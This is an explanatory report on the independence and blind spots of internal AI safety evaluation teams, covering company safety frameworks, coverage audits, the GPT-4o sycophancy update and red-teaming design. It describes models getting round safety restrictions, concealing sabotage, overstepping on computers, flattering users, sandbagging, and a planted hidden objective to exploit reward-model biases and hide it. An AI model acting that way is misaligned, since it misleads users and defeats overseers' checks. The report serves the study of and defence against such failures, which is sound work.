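# The independence and blind spots of internal AI safety evaluation teams

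## What internal safety evaluation teams do

An internal safety evaluation team is a group of employees at an AI company who test its models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, both before release and while the public uses them. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of large general-purpose models run such teams because they cannot tell from a model's design what it will do. A model develops its abilities during training on enormous quantities of text and further training that adjusts it, so the developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

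Several groups usually share the work. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts and measures abilities that could lead to catastrophe, research teams that work on whether models reliably follow human intent, and platform safety teams that monitor use after release, act against misuse and share what they learn with colleagues. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company, weighs risk levels and safeguards. A document strongly influences what all these people look for.

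### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what must happen when a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists recurring parts that include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the policy. Companies also promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which is called elicitation. Without enough elicitation, a dangerous model can appear weak.

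OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example, although OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. Staff must be able to identify a causal path to the harm and measure the capability with tests that closely reflect the potential for harm. The harm must also be severe, new (not already possible with existing tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

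Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it opens an unprecedented route to harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological weapon.

These thresholds affect how the team spends its time as well as what the company decides. Before each release covered by the framework, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the tracked categories and compare the results with warning scores they set in advance. If no result reaches its warning score, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, slower work follows, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI also studies and periodically reviews research categories that have no thresholds,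 such as a model's tendency to underperform on purpose in tests.

A framework can exempt a model from testing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required new tests only if a model was "notably more capable" in risky areas (roughly a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort) or had accumulated six months' worth of further tuning. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic chose to run automated tests.

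Law now shapes the lists too. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet a California statute and the European Union's code of practice. The framework sets a far lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among its risks.

### From training to release

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, went through a fairly typical sequence of evaluations. Anthropic ran most of them in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. To assess catastrophic risks, Anthropic's staff generally test several snapshots of a model during training, so that they see the trend as well as the final result. They also use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model's refusal to discuss a dangerous subject reveals little about how much it knows.

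Capability tests measure what a model can do. For Opus 5, they included automated biology tests and five cyber evaluations, in which the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but worse than Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran its own cyber tests. If a model is no more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic may skip the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help.

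Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic ran an automated audit that scored Opus 5 on behaviours such as misleading users and cooperating with misuse. Its staff also reviewed training data, analysed the model's internal workings and monitored its use inside the company. The monitoring caught attempts to get round safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model made these attempts to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

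Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or software, to make a system fail, so that staff can find the failure before it does harm. Both employees and outsiders do it. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to snapshots of the model over several months; they came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

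If a model has a dangerous ability, the team then has to test the safeguards around it: refusal training, automated filters, and access limits. For Opus 5, both Anthropic's staff and outside testers tried to defeat the cyber safeguards. OpenAI's staff describe this work in a Safeguards Report, which lists the protections against each route to harm and estimates the remaining risk.

With each model, Anthropic publishes a system card that reports the model's safety testing. It also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at the time and present evidence and arguments that the risk from them is at a stated level.

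The testers do not decide whether a model is released. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews their reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The leadership may also decide without the group. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's 2026 policy as giving vetoes over large advances to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. thezvi still considers the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

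A blocking evaluation is a test whose bad result stops or delays a release; staff only track the results of other tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that crosses the High threshold may not be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that crosses the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development. Worse behaviour that crosses no threshold rarely blocks a release. In February 2026 Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had become better at concealing sabotage and more prone to overstep when operating a computer, but judged that neither change affected its deployment assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar case from September, when the company released the model even though, acting as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

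A blocking result can change the terms of a release without preventing it. In August 2026, OpenAI's evaluators could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, OpenAI was preparing a broad release that reserved the strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). Companies sometimes withhold a model from general release. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to cybersecurity firms (thezvi, *Claude Mythos*), and OpenAI held back a successor to Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. According to OpenAI's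 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), since the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a model has had to pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before it reaches the public.

### Three meanings of independence

An evaluation team's independence can be organisational, financial or intellectual. Organisational independence depends on who can overrule or dismiss the evaluators, financial independence on who pays them, and intellectual independence on whether they share the developer's assumptions and methods.

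An evaluator can have one of these and lack another. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, who will have access much like an employee's. Anthropic does not employ them, so they have some organisational distance. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote the use of its AI tools.

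METR is more financially independent. It takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it receives some free use of their products. It has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff. METR chooses its own methods, but evaluators who share a building and friends with developers may well come to share their views on what can go wrong, though this closeness doesn't prove that they do.

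OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for an opinion from an outside specialist, such as a biologist who knows little about AI. The specialist may bring quite different habits of thought, but the group decides whether to ask, and the leadership can set the answer aside.

A team of employees can never be financially independent of its employer. It can have some organisational and intellectual independence, but the company controls how much. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Intellectual independence probably matters most for finding failures that nobody planned for, because even an evaluator who can't be dismissed will miss what they never thought to look for. Organisational independence becomes important later, once somebody has found something unwelcome.

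### Known risks and unlisted failures

Companies have trouble measuring some of the dangers they have identified. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe. Its staff could not determine with full confidence whether Opus 5 passed that threshold, so they assumed it did and applied the matching protections. Tests can also become too easy. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the model had saturated Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning it scored too high for the results to be informative, and that the staff were relying on impressions instead. In cases like these, the evaluators at least know what they don't know. They can build a better test or leave a margin for error, as OpenAI does when it treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what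 a model can do.

Neither remedy works for a failure mode, a distinct way a system can go wrong, that nobody has listed, because there is no test to improve and no threshold at which to leave a margin. The team has a blind spot, meaning that its tests, instructions and habits would not reveal the failure even if it were present. In April 2025, for example, an update led GPT-4o to flatter its users, a behaviour for which OpenAI had no release test. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk do not help with unlisted failures, because they require that somebody can already trace the causal path to the harm and measure the ability behind it.

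*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats risk identification as a separate stage that comes before analysing how likely or severe the risks are. It notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Misuse is arguably easier to anticipate than unintended failures, because staff can put themselves in the place of a malicious user.

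A team may also list a general kind of danger but not the particular form it takes. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) that the company's tests may have missed. Anthropic's staff argue that a severe and pervasive form is very unlikely. They base this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad results, an examination of how they trained the current models, and their behaviour tests. The argument from earlier models is weakest for failures that appear only with greater ability, and Anthropic lists sudden change with scale among the report's limitations, along with the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes. In July, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable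 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates it as low because incidents during cyber evaluations had left the company less certain.

### Insiders and their limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop AI models, says outside assessment can complement internal work but cannot replace it, because internal teams deeply understand their systems and how the company built them. The forum has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is a good one. Anthropic's staff could follow Opus 5 through training, read its training data and watch colleagues use it, which few outsiders can do.

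Outside evaluators also have less time than employees, who can begin months earlier. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra and received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. When an ability is dangerous enough to need safeguards during development, somebody has to check for it long before a release date exists.

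There is a case against relying on employees alone, even if all of them are honest. They work for a company that wants to release its models, and the rules reflect some of that pressure. OpenAI's framework commits the Safety Advisory Group to recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. It also permits OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Both provisions are defensible, but they mean that the evaluators' recommendations have to take account of disruption and competition as well as danger.

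Shared assumptions are harder to correct than incentives because people inside the company can hold them without feeling any conflict. If the same company decides which harms are plausible, builds the tests and interprets the scores, a harm it overlooks at the start can go unnoticed at every later stage. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that assessors who bring methods from cybersecurity or safety engineering may explore new failure modes that standard AI evaluations miss. But such assessors are scarce, and even outsiders may share the company's outlook. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, which will probably mean their careers have crossed with those of the people they assess.

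## Checking what the safety framework leaves out

People inside a company may not notice the assumptions they share, but some of those assumptions leave gaps in its written safety framework. An auditor can find these gaps by comparing the harms the company worries about with the tests it runs before a release. This is a coverage audit, and it needs no special access to the model.

For each harm in the safety framework, the auditor first writes down the test that should reveal it, when staff run that test, and what result would stop the release. If nobody can name a result that would stop the release, staff are only tracking the harm, whatever the test is called in the framework.

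The auditor then adds concerns recorded elsewhere in the company, such as in research plans, testers' notes, user complaints and the description of how its models ought to behave. Safety frameworks mainly cover catastrophes, so they leave out many ordinary concerns. The most useful finding is a concern that appears in several of these sources but has no test, because somebody probably understands it well enough to build a test for it.

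It also helps to start from the tests and ask which harm each one is meant to detect. Somebody other than the framework's author should do this checking, since authors tend to remember what they meant to cover. Outsiders can do a rough version of the check using published frameworks and system cards, but they can't see the research plans or the testers' notes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

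OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o sycophantic is a good case to practise on, because the company published a detailed account of its review. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), whose authors include former chief technologists of American regulators.

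During training, OpenAI adjusts a model by having it write answers and rewarding those that score well on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

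The company then reviewed the combined model in four ways. Staff ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to measure personality, general usefulness, and abilities such as mathematics and coding. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Staff also ran safety evaluations, which mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users. Finally, they ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one.

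The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch the update.

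The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gives enough detail to fill in much of the audit as it would have stood that month:

| Concern | Check before release | Could a bad result block the release? |
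|---|---|---|
| Direct harm by malicious users | Safety evaluations | Yes |
| Severe harm through biology or hacking | Capability tests, for models that might be at the frontier | Yes |
| Poor answers about suicide or health | Safety evaluations | Unclear |
| Invented facts and deception | Some evaluations | Seldom; staff mostly tracked progress |
| Emotional reliance on the model | None; research only | No |
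| Sycophancy | None | No |

The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If people enjoy flattery, their ratings will train a model to flatter them and then make that model look successful in the test. An auditor should therefore ask whether a test relies on the same signal as the training it is supposed to check.

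Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI largely agreed, writing that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures and that launching was "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI knew and had not tested

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process. Nobody seems to have foreseen that this combination of changes would make the model sycophantic.

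A test for sycophancy could have caught the change in behaviour even if nobody had predicted its cause. OpenAI was right to evaluate the combined model as well as its parts, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A coverage audit in March 2025 would probably have exposed this gap, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

That is easier to say in hindsight. A document like the Model Spec contains many expectations, and an audit might have found dozens without a test. The auditor would have needed a reason to put sycophancy near the top of the list. The training changes provided one, because a company that starts rewarding a model for users' approval has an obvious reason to check whether the model has become sycophantic. It makes sense to repeat the audit whenever training changes, and to ask what behavior each change might encourage.

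Georgetown Law also points to two events in the weeks before the update. OpenAI reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing, and on 15 April it removed mass manipulation from the risks that its framework required it to assess before release. Neither event clearly explains the failure. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for flattery, and a test for mass manipulation might well have missed a chatbot that agreed with people too much.

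How much OpenAI knew is still uncertain. Georgetown Law asked what internal reports had recorded about sycophancy and who authorised the release, and OpenAI's published account does not fully answer either question.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was rough or qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept these promises.

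The Model Spec remains a useful place to look for gaps. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An auditor could ask which of those shortfalls OpenAI measures before each release, and which could delay a release.

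### What the current frameworks cover

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework ten days before the GPT-4o update, and it wrote another framework to comply with the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. It sets "critical" levels for abilities that could lead to severe harm and, for some risks, lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

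| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Included with chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | No threshold | Critical level |
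| AI that speeds up AI research | High and Critical thresholds | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| Models that evade human control | Under research; mostly exploratory tiers in the legal framework | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Tracked level |
| Manipulation | Legal framework only, without tiers | No threshold | Exploratory critical level |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company tested Claude Opus 5 for cyber abilities. Someone who read only the policy would get the wrong idea of what the company's staff test, and wouldn't learn what cyber result, if any, must stop a release.

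OpenAI's treatment of manipulation has the opposite gap. Its legal framework includes the risk, but OpenAI considers many forms of it, such as influence operations, easier to address by monitoring a product after release than by testing a model beforehand. The GPT-4o case gives some support to both approaches. Monitoring exposed the problem within about two days, but by then OpenAI had released the update in a product with roughly 500 million weekly users.

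None of the three companies sets a threshold for sycophancy. Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation comes closest, but a model reaches it only if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale. A model could flatter millions of people and stay well below that level. Omitting a sycophancy threshold may be reasonable in a document about catastrophes, provided that another document requires staff to test for sycophancy.

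#### How a new risk gets onto the list

OpenAI's research categories cover risks that the company is studying and may later track. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the findings on each one justify recommending a change to the framework. Because OpenAI tracks only risks that its staff can measure, it cannot track a serious danger until someone learns to measure it, although it may take precautions in the meantime. For example, if staff suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose, they can assume a conservative upper bound on its capabilities.

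OpenAI can also remove risks from its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the 2025 revision for its clearer categories and emphasis on emerging threats, while others objected to the changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas. Whether or not a removal is justified, an auditor should find out where the tests for that risk went and who is now responsible for them.

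Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can change the policy quickly, and revised it four times between April and July 2026. Those revisions mostly adjusted existing thresholds and review arrangements, and none added a new category of risk. Anthropic must also explain in each risk report how it chose the dangers to assess. Readers can dispute that explanation, but a report appears only every three to six months.

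Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Its staff also keep looking for other areas of severe risk as part of their research. They added harmful manipulation in September 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported. They set the critical levels by analyzing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. This method is sensible, but it leaves out any path that the staff did not foresee.

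#### Whether a worry without a number can stop a release

OpenAI's promise of May 2025 is the clearest yes, but the company made it in an account of a failure, after it had published its framework. Somewhat encouragingly, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so behaviour evidently counts for more than it did. It is much less certain whether a few testers with a vague sense of unease could delay an ordinary update.

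Anthropic leaves more to judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy commits it to delays only for models that have crossed its threshold for automated research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures of their own. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", which allows a pause over a qualitative concern but does not require one.

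Anthropic's employees have two formal ways to object. They can report a breach of the policy, anonymously or not, but a strange new behaviour may not breach it. They can also comment on a draft risk report, and their comments go to the chief executive and later to the board and the trust. Commenting is better suited to concerns the policy doesn't list, but a small model update could be released and replaced between reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a new public model only when it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

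Under Google DeepMind's framework, expert opinion can help trigger an alert that a model is nearing a critical level, so qualitative evidence has some influence, but only for risks the framework already lists. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind will deem its risk acceptable for further development and release. The framework covers only severe and significant risks, and Google's other safety practices might still stop the model. The framework describes only briefly who would make such a decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement.

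### Longer lists and unlisted concerns

One objection to this auditing is that it adds risk categories and paperwork. Each new category takes time from people who might otherwise investigate something new, and accumulated procedures can hide a new kind of failure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the company's 2025 framework, presented "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" as an improvement.

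Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. Its first policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. At the same time, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks". Instead, teams had to use all the evidence to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

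This is one company's account of its own workload, and the company had an interest in lighter duties. It also concerns how often staff repeated their tests, not how many harms they covered. But the same people usually do both, so a much longer list of harms would probably add to their workload.

The GPT-4o case suggests that a single addition to a safety framework can help a good deal. Researchers at Anthropic had studied sycophancy in 2023, and Georgetown Law lists public sets of test questions for it, so OpenAI would not have needed new science to test for it in April 2025. The complaint about paperwork is fairer when a company adds a category without a test, or a test whose results would not change its decision. For instance, naming manipulation in a legal document does little before a launch if nobody has to measure it.

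A framework needs a way to handle unlisted concerns more than it needs a longer list, because no list can include a failure that nobody has imagined. OpenAI's only reported warning before the launch came from testers who had not been told to look for sycophancy and could not quite name what bothered them. They needed someone with a duty to investigate their unease before the company released the model.

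Such a procedure could be modest. A tester would describe the concern in a sentence or two and attach the conversations that prompted it. A named person would have to respond before launch, and could hold the release for a few days while staff built a rough test. For GPT-4o, staff might have compared the old and new versions' answers to the same questions, then tried a public sycophancy test. If managers released the model anyway, they would record why. Someone must have the power to hold a release, but who that should be is a separate question.

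This might not have worked, because some of the testers were thinking about tone and style, and a quick investigation might have covered only those. False alarms are also a risk, and OpenAI did not report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they have doubts about most updates, an automatic veto would stop too many releases, and managers would soon learn to ignore it. A short hold with a duty to answer the testers' doubts seems better than a veto, at least until companies keep records of how often such doubts prove right.

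Those records would also show whether the procedure was still working. If they contained no concerns outside the framework after a year of frequent releases, staff had most likely stopped reporting them. If staff reported many such concerns but none delayed a launch or led to a new test, they would have little reason to keep reporting them.

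## Designing red-teaming that can find unforeseen failures

A tester can report an unlisted concern only after running into it. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the company asks testers to look for, whom it invites, how much time and access it gives them, and what staff do with the findings.

### A narrow brief or an open one

A narrow brief names the failure testers should try to produce. Anthropic wrote one to test its constitutional classifiers, automated filters meant to stop people from extracting dangerous information from a model. It asked testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for defeating the filters across a range of forbidden questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and Anthropic reported that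 nobody found a universal jailbreak.

When red-teamers have a specific goal, such as finding jailbreaks, their results are easy to interpret because everyone knows what they were attempting, and staff can repeat the exercise on the next version. But testers looking for jailbreaks have no reason to mention that the model has begun to flatter people.

An open brief asks testers to look for anything harmful or odd. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found that broad goals were more common than specific ones. Organisers hoped that broad goals would lead testers to try many different things, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because they could easily get the model to produce it.

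Organisers can discourage this by changing what earns credit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends rewarding thorough discovery over minimal effort and ensuring that attack strategies vary between exercises. A simple way to reward thoroughness is to give credit only for the first example of each kind of failure.

It also helps to have testers discuss everyday problems with the old and new versions of a model and report any difference they can't explain. Someone could have written these instructions for GPT-4o's testers without having thought of sycophancy.

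The brief should also state whether testers are examining a model or a finished product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most current work focuses narrowly on technical vulnerabilities in models. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team tries to attack whole systems as a real adversary would, guided by a written classification of threats. Testers who examine only the model may miss failures that depend on a product's memory or its connection to email.

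Most companies need both an open brief and one that names specific risks. The open brief should probably come first, before testers have a named risk in mind. If every finding from the open brief then fits a risk category the company already had, either the brief was too narrow or the testers read it too narrowly.

### Who is on the team

Engineers belong on the team because they know what changed in training, which is often the best clue to what may have gone wrong. But they tend to use a model in much the way its developers expect. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for failures they can imagine from their own stage of life. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take for friendly conversation. One of their examples is a voice assistant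 that instructed a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

Williams and Scurrell, who both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, propose choosing experts by the ages of the people at risk. Child psychologists would cover the young, human factors specialists working adults, and experts in ageing and cognition older people, with security analysts working across all three groups. They think that older people face several vulnerabilities at once, including isolation and a declining ability to judge what an AI system is, while existing protections mostly concern children. The proposal is sensible, but researchers have not yet measured whether such a panel finds more failures than an ordinary one.

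Internal teams may also miss failures in languages they don't speak. Longpre (2025) estimated in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that AI systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, and doubted that internal teams had a fluent speaker of each. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4o in 2024 together spoke 45 languages. But a company updates its models far more often than it can assemble such a group, so it makes sense to keep some of these testers on call.

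Ordinary users can help too. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends inviting members of the public to test systems under controlled conditions, to complement experts and widen the range of risks tested. But a large crowd can be less varied than it looks. In an exercise with 324 American crowdworkers described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

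Red teams have not been very diverse so far. *STAR* (2024) notes that in earlier studies most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most testing was in English. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people who did red-teaming in China or worked closely with it. The oldest was 35, so none of them knew firsthand what it is like to be old. Only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. This sample is small and may not be typical.

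A team's makeup affects how testers judge a conversation as well as what they try. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites evidence that members of a stereotyped group rate the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders do. It also warns that researchers know little about how the work affects testers psychologically. Provoking abuse of their own group is a lot to ask of people, and a company that asks it should let them stop at any time.

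A badly chosen red team often becomes obvious only after release, when complaints come mainly from people unlike the testers. An earlier sign is that the testers rarely disagree about how harmful something is.

### Time and access

In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, organisers limited crowdworkers' time by person or by task, while experts could usually work for longer. The crowds concentrated on harms they could produce quickly, so more complicated ones may have gone untested. A short exercise favours failures that appear within one or two exchanges, so a model that becomes steadily more flattering over a long conversation could easily pass.

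Some failures take longer to develop than any red-teaming exercise lasts. Williams and Scurrell point out that emotional dependence builds over months of use, and they conclude that only monitoring after release can detect it. Even if testers simulated a long relationship with a model, they could hardly reproduce the loneliness a user might develop.

Organisers can judge whether an exercise was long enough by noting when each new kind of failure first appeared. If new kinds were still appearing on the last day, the exercise ended too early. If nothing new appeared after the first afternoon, organisers should bring in different people before deciding that the model is sound.

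Testers' access ranges from a chat window to the model's inner workings. Most testers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied used an API, which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Experts sometimes got a version without safeguards. Limited access is cheaper and more secure, and it resembles what most attackers have. But a tester who sees only answers has to guess why the model gave them, and may not know which odd answers are worth pursuing.

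### The hidden-objective experiment

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known evidence on access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). In a blind test at Anthropic, they gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The aim concerned reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. These programs can have biases, and a model that exploits them will score well without giving better answers. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that did this whenever it could and concealed the fact. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3, a freely available model, and described how the training went:

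1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places or for film recommendations.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers. They held back five, to see whether it would exploit biases that it had only read about.
3. They tried to make the model reveal its aim, then trained it further so that the same attempts would fail.

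The Llama version exploited the five biases the researchers had held back, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to produce responses that reward models rate highly, as well as a set of specific habits.

The four teams in the original experiment did not know the objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained the model. Three teams could examine its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it.

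The successful teams searched the training data, which contained the documents about biases. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. They also prompted the model to write in a role other than the assistant, because its training in concealment applied mainly to the assistant role.

This is good evidence that access can help, but it doesn't show how much. Only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed anyway. The methods are also less dependable than the result suggests. Prompts that changed the model's role revealed information about the biases in 1.2% or 11.4% of the original model's responses, depending on the method, but almost never worked on the Llama version. In another blind test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably pick out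 models that underperformed on purpose.

#### Why a planted flaw is weaker evidence

A natural flaw would probably be harder to find. One reason is that the training data contained documents about the biases that the model exploited, so a team that searched the data well could find much of the answer there. By contrast, nobody had written documents explaining that GPT-4o would become sycophantic.

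Planted flaws may also leave clearer traces inside a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that narrow additional training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal workings. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Participants in an auditing game also have good reason to expect a flaw, whereas staff examining a real model before launch may hope not to find one.

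Planted flaws are still useful because the experimenters know what the auditors should find. When staff audit an ordinary model and find nothing, they have no known answer to check that result against. The sensible use of such games is to identify methods that fail even on planted flaws, since those methods are unlikely to do better on natural ones.

### Recording and ranking findings

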